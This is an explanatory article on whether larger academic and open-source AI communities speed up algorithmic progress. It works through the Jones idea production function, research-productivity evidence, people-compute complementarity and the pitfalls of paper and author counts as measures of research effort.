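# Do larger academic and open-source AI communities speed up algorithmic progress? The evidence, and how a field's speed of discovery is measured

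## What it means for a research field to speed up

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program gets better at a task by adjusting itself to data, instead of following rules that a person wrote. It was a small academic specialty until 2012, when a neural network named AlexNet won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Researchers, companies and investors then moved into the field in large numbers. Over the same years, the systems became far more capable, and better methods greatly reduced the computation needed to get the same result. The question is whether the field's growth caused any of that improvement in methods. This question matters most for the open part of the field, which consists of university groups, company researchers who publish, and volunteers who share code and models.

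If academic and open-source researchers contribute a lot to the pace of progress, publishing a method or releasing a model speeds up every developer, including careless and hostile ones, and withholding it significantly slows the field. If they contribute little, secrecy causes little delay, and the case for or against openness has to rest on other reasons.

### Compute, algorithmic progress, benchmarks and open weights

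Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a piece of work uses, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, roughly single additions or multiplications). Training compute is used to train a final model, while experimental compute is used to try out ideas, most of which never reach a product. Experimental compute can be much larger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI put 10% of its 2024 research compute into final training runs and 90% into experiments.

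Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same result with less compute, or a better result with the same compute. A common estimate is that methods improve threefold a year. At that rate, in an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so efficiency doubles when the compute halves. By their figure, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which works out at about 2.5-fold a year.

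A benchmark is a fixed test with a numerical score, which lets people compare models that different groups built. In MNIST, an early benchmark, the program has to name handwritten digits. The best published score on a benchmark at a given date is called the state of the art. Many benchmarks have a maximum score, and once models reach it, later improvements in methods can't raise the score. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) gives MNIST as an example, because modern models get a perfect score on it.

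A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training. A model has open weights when its developer lets anyone download and run them, as the Chinese company Alibaba does with its Qwen models. Hugging Face (2026), which runs a major website for sharing such models, counts more than 113,000 models derived from the Qwen family. Open source requires more than open weights. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) distinguishes the two by access to data and code, since someone who has only the weights can adapt the finished model but cannot fully study or change the decisions that went into making it.

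### Three kinds of speeding up

People who say that a field is speeding up may mean that more people work in it and write more papers and code. They may mean that its methods improve by a larger factor each year than they used to. Or they may mean that it got a head start, reaching some level of performance sooner than it otherwise would have, which can happen without any lasting change in its pace.

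In the second sense, a field speeds up when its rate of discovery rises, which is easy to confuse with having a high rate. A field whose methods improve threefold every year is progressing quickly but not speeding up, because its rate of improvement is constant.

This table illustrates the differences with invented data for three fields that publish the same number of papers. The last three columns give the compute, in arbitrary units, that each field needs to reach the same benchmark score.

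| Year | Papers, in each field | Compute needed: steady pace | Compute needed: head start | Compute needed: faster discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 800 | 400 | 400 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 400 | 200 | 100 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 200 | 100 | 25 |
| 4 | 16,000 | 100 | 50 | about 6 |

In the steady field, the number of papers rises sixteenfold, but the rate of discovery stays the same, with the required compute halving in the fourth year just as it did in the first. In the head-start field, the required compute falls by a factor of four in one year and then goes back to halving, so the field stays exactly one year ahead of the steady field. Only the faster field, in the last column, has sped up, assuming that all three fields were halving their required compute each year before year 0. At the end of year 1, the head-start field and the faster field look identical,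 so an observer could not tell which had sped up. Likewise, after a burst of progress in AI, it takes several more years of data to tell a one-time jump from a new trend.

A steady rate of progress in a growing field does not show that the extra researchers contributed nothing. Each halving may have been harder to find than the one before, and progress might have slowed without them. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady improvement has taken ever more research effort, a pattern that growth theory expresses as an equation. Measuring the extra researchers' contribution would require comparing the field with how it would have progressed over the same years with fewer people, which nobody can observe.

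Activity and progress also grow at different rates in real data. Douglas and Verstyuk compared counts of AI papers and patents with a performance index they built from 8,858 pairings of a task and a dataset. The counts have doubled about every ten years over several decades, while the index doubled every two and a half to three years. The paper count therefore grew more slowly than measured performance, the opposite of the invented case. But the index also rises when researchers introduce new benchmarks, so it partly measures activity. Activity can also rise without more people. In the headline of its *Octoverse* (2026), GitHub announces record numbers of commits and pushes (saved and uploaded changes to code) as developers build with AI agents.

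### Who does the research

Universities write most AI papers but build very few of the prominent systems. *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, counts about 258,000 AI publications in 2024. Academia accounts for 68.1% of those with known affiliations. The research group Epoch AI keeps a hand-picked list of notable models, and of the 95 on it from 2025, one came from academia alone.

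Companies made 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, while producing 11.5% of the papers. They include frontier developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which train models at or near the highest capability of the day. Companies produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2022 and six in 2024, and developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 models. Neither number proves that companies share fewer ideas than before, since recent papers are still accumulating citations, but the missing code limits what outsiders can learn from a release.

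The volunteers are the hardest to count. GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, hosted about 5.6 million AI-related projects in 2025. Only 206,880 of them had at least ten stars, the site's equivalent of a bookmark, and Stanford HAI describes most of the rest as personal or experimental work. Hugging Face reports 13 million users, more than two million public models and over 500,000 public datasets, but the user figure counts accounts, and a large share of the account holders presumably only download things. Models published by individuals and small unaffiliated groups rose from 17% of the site's downloads before 2022 to 39% in 2025. Much of these publishers' work is shrinking, adapting and repackaging models that companies trained. That work is useful and some of it requires new methods, but it differs from finding a better way to train a model.

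Growth in one community is therefore weak evidence of growth in another. A rising paper count mostly reflects activity at universities, and a rising repository count reflects activity by hobbyists, students and, increasingly, software agents.

### How growth could speed discovery, or slow it

Douglas and Verstyuk start from the simplest assumption, that ideas arrive at a rate proportional to the number of scientists, so doubling the scientists doubles the rate. The dispute is over whether output per scientist stays constant as a field grows.

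The best reason to expect a larger field to progress faster is that it tries more ideas in parallel. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), recent efficiency gains come largely from many small changes that add up, and much less from rare breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. If so, more researchers should find more improvements. But someone has to test each idea, and tests use compute. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a possible bottleneck. If people and compute are strong complements, a thousand new researchers without more chips would mostly add untested proposals.

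Sharing is another way a community might speed up progress. When a group publishes code or a model, others start from where that group finished, a benefit economists call a spillover. A released model may lift everyone to a higher level at once without changing the later rate of improvement (the head-start column of the table). Released code and training recipes seem more likely to raise that rate, because people can use them to run the next experiment.

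A bigger field also contains more exceptional people, and university groups train many of the people companies later hire. A bigger field attracts money too, which buys chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which more capable models bring in revenue or investment, which pays for more compute, which helps produce the next improvement. A community could speed up discovery by making the field look worth funding, even if it made no discoveries itself.

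However, researchers also duplicate one another's work. Two teams that unknowingly test the same change spend twice the effort on one result, and this happens more often when companies keep their findings private. Attention is also limited, so a good idea may go unread if it appears at the wrong time. About half of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, while the top 200 models account for 49.6% of all downloads, and engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average.

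A larger field produces more false positives. If a thousand teams each try a change that does nothing, some will score slightly better by chance, and a few will publish the result. Other researchers then spend time and compute finding out that the gain wasn't real. Larger projects also need more coordination. GitHub's *What to expect for open source in 2026* (2026) reports roughly 36 million new developers in 2025, spread so widely that projects can no longer rely on contributors sharing working hours.

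Lastly, a large field may converge on one approach. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) traces topics at five major conferences from 2017 to 2025 and finds that large language models and diffusion models (a family of image generators) surged abruptly, while reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, grew steadily. Convergence helps in the short run because everyone who uses the same design benefits when it improves. It also leads people to abandon other approaches, and that loss is nearly impossible to measure because nobody knows what those approaches would have become.

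### Why cause is hard to establish

All of these mechanisms are plausible, so their net effect has to be estimated from evidence. That is difficult because the inputs to AI progress have grown together since 2012. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names compute, algorithms and data as the three inputs to progress at the frontier, and all three have grown dramatically in recent years. According to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues, staff at frontier developers grew two- to threefold a year in 2023–2025, while the total number of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. When two inputs rise at nearly the same rate, crediting all the progress to people fits the record about as well as crediting it all to chips. The sample is also small, as Douglas and Verstyuk point out, because it consists of a few decades of yearly figures, each closely related to the last.

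Progress may also cause a field to grow. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that headcount at AI laboratories has grown by about 140% a year since then. ChatGPT's success very probably led to many of those hires. Students and investors choose fields that are making progress, so a field's size would correlate with its progress even if the newcomers contributed nothing. Economists have known about a general form of this problem since a 1944 paper by Marschak and Andrews, which Douglas and Verstyuk cite. Managers who learn that their firm has become more productive change how many people and machines they use, so a simple regression of output on inputs gives a wrong estimate of the inputs' effect.

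Research effort has become harder to measure. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement of July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Headcounts leave out the work those models do. They also mix researchers with sales and legal staff, because companies seldom publish the breakdown.

It would help to find a change in the number of researchers that was unrelated to how well the field was going, or a setting in which compute stays fixed while researchers come and go. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies run an experiment by randomly varying the staff and experimental compute they give to teams, though they concede that this would be expensive. Their cheapest substitute is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with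 both.

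## What growth theory predicts when a field gains researchers

Managers who answered such a survey would be describing, roughly, what economists call an idea production function, an equation that relates a technology's growth rate to the research effort going into it and the level it has already reached. Most later work uses the version that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Jones had noticed that the United States employed far more researchers than it had decades earlier, yet its economy was growing no faster. Economists have since applied his equation to crops, medicine, computer chips and software.

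### The Jones equation

The equation has two variables, A and E, and three fixed parameters:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

A is the level of the technology. For algorithms, it can stand for efficiency, so A triples when the required compute falls to a third. E is research effort, in the simplest version the number of researchers. The constant θ (theta) sets the overall speed and adjusts for the choice of units.

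The crowding parameter, λ (lambda), determines how much the pace of progress at a given moment rises with effort. Doubling E multiplies the pace by 2^λ. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.4, they make progress only 1.32 times as fast, because some of them repeat one another's work, an effect economists call "stepping on toes."

The difficulty parameter, β (beta), determines how much harder further gains become as the technology improves. If research effort stays the same, each doubling of the technology level, A, multiplies its growth rate by 2^(−β), so a β of 1 halves the growth rate each time. If β is zero, ideas don't get harder to find, and a fixed number of researchers can sustain the same growth rate forever.

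Now suppose that progress is steady, so that A grows at a constant rate, g_A. The right-hand side of the equation must then be constant too. The improving technology pulls it down at the rate β × g_A, while growing effort pushes it up at the rate λ × g_E, where g_E is the growth rate of effort. The two cancel out only if β × g_A = λ × g_E, which rearranges to:

g_A = (λ/β) × g_E = r × g_E

The ratio r is the returns to research effort. (Growth rates here are continuously compounded, so threefold growth a year is ln 3, or about 1.10.) In the long run, the pace of discovery depends on how fast research effort grows, not on the size of the field. If two fields both double their researchers every year, they eventually progress at the same rate, even if one is ten times larger. The larger field's level of technology is higher by a factor of 10^r, and that factor stays constant.

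### What happens when effort doubles

Suppose a field's methods improve threefold a year, with an r of 0.83 and a λ of 0.4, so β is about 0.48. These parameters are only a stand-in for AI, because they come from the chess program Stockfish. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) fitted the Jones equation to Stockfish's development record. With these values, effort must grow about 3.8-fold a year to sustain the threefold pace. Now suppose that effort doubles today and stays at twice what it would otherwise have been.

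Progress immediately becomes 32% faster, because 2^0.4 is 1.32. The field briefly improves at a rate of 4.3-fold a year. The speedup begins to shrink as the technology gets further ahead of where it would otherwise have been, because more advanced technology is harder to improve.

Solving the equation exactly shows how quickly this happens. Multiplying both sides by A^β shows that A^β grows each year by an amount proportional to E^λ. Doubling effort makes each new addition 1.32 times as large but leaves what the field had already accumulated unchanged. As the old stock becomes a smaller share of the total, A^β approaches 1.32 times its baseline value, and the remaining gap halves every ln 2 / (β × g_A) years, or about 1.3 years. At that point, A itself is 1.78 times its baseline, which is 2^r.

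| Years after effort doubles | Pace, compared with baseline | Level of A, compared with baseline | Lead over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% faster | the same | none |
| 1 | 17% faster | 1.29 times | 2.8 months |
| 2 | 9% faster | 1.48 times | 4.3 months |
| 3 | 5% faster | 1.60 times | 5.1 months |
| 5 | 2% faster | 1.71 times | 5.9 months |
| Long run | the same | 1.78 times | 6.3 months |

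The field ends up about six months ahead and stays there. Effort growing 3.8-fold a year would have doubled in about that time without the extra researchers.

The next table repeats the calculation with other parameters, always starting from threefold progress a year. The lower r, 0.32, is an estimate for the US economy, and the higher one, 1.44, is Erdil and colleagues' rough median for computer vision.

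| r | λ | β | Initial gain in pace | Half-life of the advantage | Final lead | Yearly growth in effort needed for the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 32% | 0.5 years | 2.4 months | 31-fold |
| 0.83 | 0.4 | 0.48 | 32% | 1.3 years | 6.3 months | 3.8-fold |
| 1.44 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 32% | 2.3 years | 10.9 months | 2.1-fold |
| 0.83 | 1 | 1.20 | 100% | 0.5 years | 6.3 months | 3.8-fold |

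The size of the final lead depends on r, and λ determines how quickly the field gains it. In the last row, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace at first, but the field still ends up six months ahead, the same as with a λ of 0.4. A survey that found a large immediate effect of extra staff would therefore provide little evidence about the size of the lasting effect.

With an r of 0.32, researchers would have to multiply 31-fold every year to sustain threefold yearly progress (last column), which no field can do. So if AI methods really do improve threefold a year, either r is well above 0.32 or something other than researchers is driving much of the progress. Staff at frontier developers has recently grown two- to threefold a year, which is closer to the figure in the row with the higher r.

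The same arithmetic gives a first estimate of how much the open community contributes. Suppose academics and volunteers supply a fifth of all effective research effort and then stop. With the chess parameters, progress would be about 9% slower at first, and the field would end up two months behind. If they supplied half the effort, the field would end up about six months behind. These estimates assume that researchers are interchangeable and that nobody's work makes anyone else more productive, so they leave out the spillovers that advocates of openness care about most.

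A change in how fast research effort grows has a lasting effect on the rate of progress. If effort grew threefold a year instead of 3.8-fold, progress would eventually settle at about 2.5-fold a year, and the field would fall further behind its original path every year. If effort stopped growing, progress would slow from threefold a year to about twofold after one year and 1.35-fold after five. Universities might therefore contribute more by training the people who allow the field to keep growing than through their own discoveries.

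Discussions of AI often treat r = 1 as a threshold. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains that this threshold applies to a future in which AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Effort would then be proportional to A, and the growth rate of A would be proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement would speed up the next. The value r = 1 is not a threshold while people do the research.

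### The evidence that ideas get harder to find

Everything above depends on β being greater than zero. If β were zero, the extra 32% would never fade, and after ten years the field would be more than three years ahead. Many growth models assume that β is zero, following one that the economist Paul Romer published in 1990. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2017 working paper by Bloom, Jones and colleagues that the *American Economic Review* published in 2020, tests this assumption.

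They divide a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it and call the result research productivity, which should stay constant if β is zero and λ is 1. To count researchers, they divide spending on research and development by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. It also gives less weight to less talented recruits, as long as employers pay them less.

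Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's Law. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a steady 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers and found that effort had risen 18-fold by 2014. Since the growth rate hadn't changed, research productivity had fallen 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. Other ways of allocating the whole industry's spending give a fall of between 8-fold and 26-fold. Counting only Intel's spending gives a 347-fold fall, because Intel was tiny in 1971. Similarly, a count of AI research that starts with a few small laboratories will show far faster growth in effort than a count of everyone in the field.

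Across the US economy, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Research productivity also fell for crop yields, and for sales growth at most of the listed companies Bloom and colleagues examined. In cancer research, the years of life saved per publication rose until the mid-1980s and fell afterwards, which led them to suggest that ideas in some areas may become easier to find before they become harder. AI may be one of those areas, because large-scale research on neural networks is recent.

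Erdil and colleagues report the paper's central estimate for the US economy as a β of about 3.1, assuming a λ of 1, which gives an r of about 0.32. Simply dividing productivity growth, 1.41% a year, by growth in research effort, 5.15% a year, gives 0.27.

Extra researchers can still be useful when research productivity is falling. Under the Jones equation, Moore's Law would have slowed long ago if chip companies had kept their 1971 staffing.

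### Objections to Bloom and colleagues

One objection is that the data can't show that researchers caused the growth. Erdil and colleagues refitted the equation to the same US figures without fixing λ in advance. Their best estimate of r was about 0.25, close to the original, but they could not rule out that λ was zero (p = 0.13), which would mean researchers had no effect. Productivity and research effort rose so closely together (a correlation of 0.974) that the 67 years of data help separate λ from β only about as much as three independent observations would. AI data have the same weakness, since effort and efficiency have both grown roughly exponentially.

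*Something is getting harder to find but it's not ideas* argues that many combinations of parameters would reproduce the pattern that Bloom and colleagues attribute to β alone. It compares the pattern to a car that burns more and more fuel without accelerating any faster, which could mean that the engine is wearing out or that the road has turned uphill. Researchers might duplicate more work, or society might put new ideas to worse use. One commenter on the essay replies that the second explanation doesn't fit computer chips, because it is hard to see who was resisting better ones.

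An essay in the magazine Asterisk develops that second explanation. If plant breeders keep producing better seeds but farmers are slow to buy them, crop yields will stagnate, and a method that infers ideas from yields would wrongly suggest that the breeders had run out of them. The essay relies on research by the economist Teresa Fort and colleagues, who counted patents instead. Among US firms, the average ratio of patents to research spending has risen by about 50% since 1977, though the data are too noisy to be sure that it rose at all. Breakthrough patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones, tripled per dollar of research spending. The newest version of that research, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), again finds that patents per unit of research have risen. Growth in a firm's patents is still associated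 with growth in its labour productivity, but the part of productivity growth that patents don't account for has declined.

Patents are an imperfect count of ideas because, as Erdil and colleagues warn, changes in patent law can alter the number of filings without any change in the underlying research. The dispute also matters less for algorithms than for the economy, because researchers can measure algorithmic efficiency in the laboratory. A training method that halves the required compute does so whether or not anyone sells it. If efficiency gains per researcher fell in AI, weak competition between firms could not explain the decline in the way that Asterisk proposes for the economy.

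A different objection concerns percentages. If a technology improves by the same absolute amount every year, its percentage growth must fall, even though nothing has slowed down. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that US productivity behaves this way. With productivity in 1947 set to 1, it has risen by about 0.0245 a year ever since. That was 2.45% of the total at the start and about half that once productivity had doubled, some forty years later. Philippon fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to the years 1947–1983 and used each to predict 1984–2019. The straight line came close, while the exponential curve predicted far too much growth. Across 23 countries, the exponential model's ten-year forecast errors were 30% to 60% larger. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, reach the same conclusion with a different statistical method, even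 when they start from the assumption that the additive model is unlikely. (This Jones is Callum Jones, not the Charles Jones of the equation.)

Bloom and colleagues largely accept the point about definitions. They count an idea as a proportional improvement, and they concede that a more accurate title would have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. But their finding that research productivity fell also holds for absolute gains. If the yearly gain in productivity stayed constant while effort rose 23-fold, then each researcher's contribution to that gain fell about 23-fold, instead of the 41-fold fall under the proportional measure. Philippon seems to have recognized this too, since he writes in a draft passage reproduced by the blogger himaginary (2022) that the additive model "does not necessarily solve" the puzzle of research productivity.

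The additive model fits AI badly. If the 700-fold gain in efficiency since GPT-2 had followed a straight line, efficiency would have improved 100-fold in the first year and only about 17% in the last, whereas estimates put the gain at roughly threefold every year. Measuring AI progress in percentages therefore seems reasonable so far, but the choice of scale still affects β. Erdil and colleagues point out that it isn't always obvious whether A should be a quantity, its logarithm or its exponential, and a field's ideas can appear to be getting harder to find on one scale but not on another.

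### Compute as a second input

The simple version of the equation counts only researchers, but AI research also needs chips for experiments, which Erdil and colleagues give as an example of a missing input. When researchers and chips grow together, an r estimated from researchers alone might still predict the effect of increasing both, but greatly overstate the effect of adding only researchers.

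How much it overstates that effect depends on whether people and compute are substitutes or complements. They are substitutes to the extent that one can replace the other. For example, a researcher who chooses experiments more carefully can get by with fewer chips, and a team with plenty of chips can try many variants without choosing carefully. They are complements to the extent that each is less useful without the other.

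Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high when one input easily replaces the other and zero when the two work only in fixed proportions. A standard formula combines researchers, L, and experimental compute, C, into a single measure of effort:

E = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). The table below uses this formula with invented equal weights. It starts with people and compute growing at the same rate, then multiplies the number of researchers while compute keeps growing as before. The change in effort is converted into a final lead using the chess value of r and the threefold baseline.

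| Relation between people and compute | Effort with 2 times the researchers | Final lead | Effort with 10 times the researchers | Final lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 1.50 times | 3.7 months | 5.50 times | 15.5 months |
| Elasticity 1 | 1.41 times | 3.1 months | 3.16 times | 10.4 months |
| Elasticity 0.5 | 1.33 times | 2.6 months | 1.82 times | 5.4 months |
| Elasticity 0.2 | 1.17 times | 1.4 months | 1.19 times | 1.6 months |
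| Fixed proportions | no change | none | no change | none |

With people as the only input, doubling them gave a lead of 6.3 months. Here it gives less than four months even when people and chips are perfect substitutes, because half of the effort comes from chips, whose number hasn't changed. When they are strong complements, a tenfold increase in researchers gives a lead only slightly longer than a doubling does. The table also shows why small changes in staffing reveal little about the elasticity. The effect of doubling the staff differs by only about two weeks between elasticities of 0.5 and 1, while the effect of a tenfold increase differs by five months.

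The evidence on which case applies to AI is indirect. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similarly rapid rates. One explanation it offers is that better hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms, which would make the two complements. But rising investment could also have produced this pattern by paying for better chips and more programmers at the same time, without either depending on the other.

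Strong complementarity between compute and researchers can also favor hiring, because the scarcer input limits progress. If a company's experimental compute grows faster than its research staff for several years, researchers become the scarcer input, and each new one contributes more than before. The total number of AI chips has recently grown slightly faster than staff at frontier developers, although that total includes chips used to serve customers and train final models.

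Most academics and open-source volunteers have little compute, so if their ideas need large experiments, they have to wait for a company with enough chips to test them. Each test takes the place of another the company could have run, so these ideas speed up progress only if they are better than the ones they displace. A company will probably find a better idea among a thousand published ones than among ten, but it also needs a way to identify that idea using little compute, such as small experiments that predict what will work in a large model.

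## Counts of papers, authors and citations

Applying the Jones equation to AI requires a number for research effort. For universities and others who publish, the obvious source is the publication record, which lists papers and their authors by year. It also shows which earlier works each paper cites, and researchers have tried to use those citations to measure discovery.

### How fast the counts have grown

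Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, where volunteers review full papers. The main general conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. ICLR submissions grew from roughly 490 in 2017 to 19,525 in 2026, according to *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026), or about 50% a year. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports that ICLR accepted 5,355 of the 2026 papers. ICML received 26,600 submissions in 2026, making it the largest machine learning conference in history, according to *Rejoinder* (2026), a paper on an ICML experiment in which authors assessed their own work.

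The earlier figures in this table come from *Position: The ML Community Must Build an AI-Augmented Peer-Review Ecosystem* (2025) and *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026). The NeurIPS figures for 2024 and 2025 cover only the main track.

| Conference | Early submissions | Submissions in 2024 | Latest submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 1,678 (2014) | 15,671 | 21,575 (2025) |
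| ICML | 6,538 (2023) | 9,653 | 26,600 (2026) |
| ICLR | about 490 (2017) | 7,262 | 19,525 (2026) |

ICLR submissions for 2027 look set to exceed 60,000, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), and may be three times the previous total. ICLR now caps each author at 20 submissions and restricts authors who have never published at a major venue. CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, caps each author at 25. Rules like these will make later counts harder to compare with earlier ones.

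Researchers also post papers on arXiv, a website that hosts preprints (papers that have not necessarily passed peer review). Li, Niu and colleagues analyzed its computer science papers from 2010 to 2025 in *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026). They treat eight of arXiv's 40 computer science categories as AI, including machine learning, computer vision, language processing and robotics. The growth rates they report imply that the number of papers in those eight categories grew about 42-fold between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025, or 33% a year. The number of people posting at least one computer science paper a year rose from about 156,000 in 2021 to 309,000 in 2025.

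### Why the series disagree

Other counts of AI research have grown much more slowly. Stanford HAI counts 258,000 AI publications for 2024, up from roughly 102,000 in 2013, with growth of only 6.3% in the last year. Douglas and Verstyuk's count has grown even more slowly, with a doubling time of ten years. The table shows how long some of the series would take to double at their average growth rates.

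| What the series counts | Period | Growth | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions to ICLR | 2017 to 2026 | 40-fold | 1.7 years |
| arXiv papers in eight AI categories | 2010–2012 to 2023–2025 | 42-fold | 2.4 years |
| All arXiv computer science papers | 2010–2012 to 2023–2025 | 12-fold | 3.6 years |
| AI publications, by Stanford HAI's count | 2013 to 2024 | 2.5-fold | 8 years |
| Computer science journal and conference papers in the bibliography DBLP | 2010 to 2023 | 2-fold | 13 years |

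Part of arXiv's growth comes from researchers becoming more likely to post their papers there. Between 2010 and 2023, the share of DBLP's active authors who also had a preprint on arXiv rose by 25 percentage points. A researcher who publishes two papers a year and starts posting them on arXiv adds two papers a year to its count without doing any more research.

Differing definitions of AI explain another part of the difference. Stanford HAI takes computer science papers from OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly work, and uses a program to assign topics based on titles and abstracts. Its topics include older parts of AI, such as logic, knowledge-based systems and evolutionary computation, and it counts about twice as many journal articles as conference papers. A broad definition gives a larger count in 2013, so the growth in neural network papers raises the total by a smaller percentage.

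Counts of people differ for similar reasons. Douglas and Verstyuk measure labor by the number of people in US computing occupations. This includes programmers who do no AI research and leaves out researchers in China, which published more AI papers than any other country in 2024. An author count gives a doctor who contributes scans to one paper the same weight as a full-time researcher, and it omits company researchers who never publish.

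About three-quarters of the people who posted their first computer science paper on arXiv between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere. Around 26,000 of the 2024 newcomers had previously published only outside computer science, mostly in medicine, the life sciences and engineering. Some of them presumably brought useful skills, but anyone who measures effort by counting authors will mistake their move for growth in the research workforce.

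*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) counted authors at 13 leading conferences and found a historical high in 2023, but this peak is almost certainly a product of the cutoff date. The study collected papers only up to the middle of 2024, so it missed that year's NeurIPS, held in December, and EMNLP, a language processing conference held in the autumn. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2025) counts 5,305 main papers at those two conferences in 2024, and both accepted more than in 2023. Li and Jin's dataset also has a dip in 2012 because one of the conferences did not meet that year.

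Indexing lags can create false peaks too, because bibliographic databases take time to add recent work. Li and Niu's team could not match 11% of arXiv's new computer science authors in 2025 to an OpenAlex profile, compared with 2% for earlier years, and they treat DBLP's figures after 2023 as incomplete. A decline in the last year or two of any series could be due to this lag. Submission counts for NeurIPS and ICLR, which have no such lag, rose by 38% and 60% respectively between 2024 and 2025.

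### What a paper count measures

A paper count records how often people decided something was worth writing up. Counting only accepted papers adds limited information, because conferences accept a fairly steady share of submissions. NeurIPS accepted about 25% of its submissions in 2014 and 26% in 2024, so its accepted papers increased tenfold because its submissions did.

Reviewers also disagree about which papers are good. NeurIPS has twice had separate committees judge the same papers, and each time roughly half of the accepted list would have changed under an independent rerun. The disagreement was about as large in the second experiment, even though submissions had grown more than fivefold. Adding up submissions across conferences also counts some papers more than once, because authors often send a rejected paper to the next conference. The same paper can appear in the totals for NeurIPS,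 ICLR and ICML within a year.

A natural suspicion is that the counts have grown because each researcher writes more papers. Li and colleagues tested this by splitting the growth into two parts:

papers = authors × papers per author

If each paper is divided equally among its authors, so that four coauthors get a quarter of a paper each, the number of papers equals the number of authors times the average number of papers per author. By this count, growth in the number of authors accounts for 102.7% of the growth in AI papers on arXiv, which is more than 100% because papers per author fell slightly. At ICLR, submissions grew 23.9-fold between 2017 and 2025, while the number of distinct authors grew 25-fold.

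Individual publication lists have nonetheless become longer. The average computer science author on arXiv appeared on 1.54 papers a year in 2010–2012 and 2.36 in 2023–2025. But the average team grew from 2.64 authors to 4.75, so each author's share fell from 0.58 of a paper a year to 0.50. The lists grew mostly because researchers collaborated more, and a department that compared them would wrongly conclude that its staff had become more productive.

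More than half of the people who posted a computer science paper in 2021 posted none in 2025, and about two-thirds of the 2025 authors had joined since 2021. These newcomers contributed an average of 0.33 of a paper, compared with 0.99 for authors who were active in both years. Much of the growth in headcount therefore comes from people who contributed a fraction of one paper, so a doubling of authors probably represents less than a doubling of research effort.

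Papers that apply AI to other fields also raise the totals. In *From inference to prediction*, Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026) searched OpenAlex for titles and abstracts that mention any of 255 machine learning techniques or related terms, and found 4.9 million publications from 1990 to 2025. Only 28% are in computer science, with 23% in engineering and 15% in medicine. The terms include linear and logistic regression, statistical methods much older than modern AI, so a hospital study that relates a disease to age can count as machine learning. They cite Ding and colleagues (2026), who sorted papers involving AI by the role AI plays in them and found that most use it as a tool. Such papers may be valuable to medicine, but they rarely improve the algorithms. Counts limited to machine learning conferences exclude most of this work.

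### Papers written with language models

Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, authors have been able to draft text much faster, so the same research may now yield more papers. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, studied about 2.1 million preprints across the sciences. They used word patterns in abstracts to detect which authors had started writing with language models, then compared each author's output before and after. Output rose by 24% to 89%, depending on the field and the author's background. Complex writing used to be a sign of a stronger paper, but among papers written with these tools it had become a sign of a weaker one.

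The size of the gain is disputed. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) point out in a comment that dating an author's adoption by the first detected paper can bias the estimate upward. The detector has five chances to flag an author who writes five papers in one month, so adoption dates tend to fall in busy periods, and some of the apparent gain comes from the busy period itself.

Li and colleagues found that between 2022 and 2025, when these tools spread, growth in the number of authors still accounted for 99% of the growth in computer science papers, or 91% if each paper is credited entirely to its first author (usually the person who did most of the work). More papers per person can therefore explain at most about a tenth of the recent growth.

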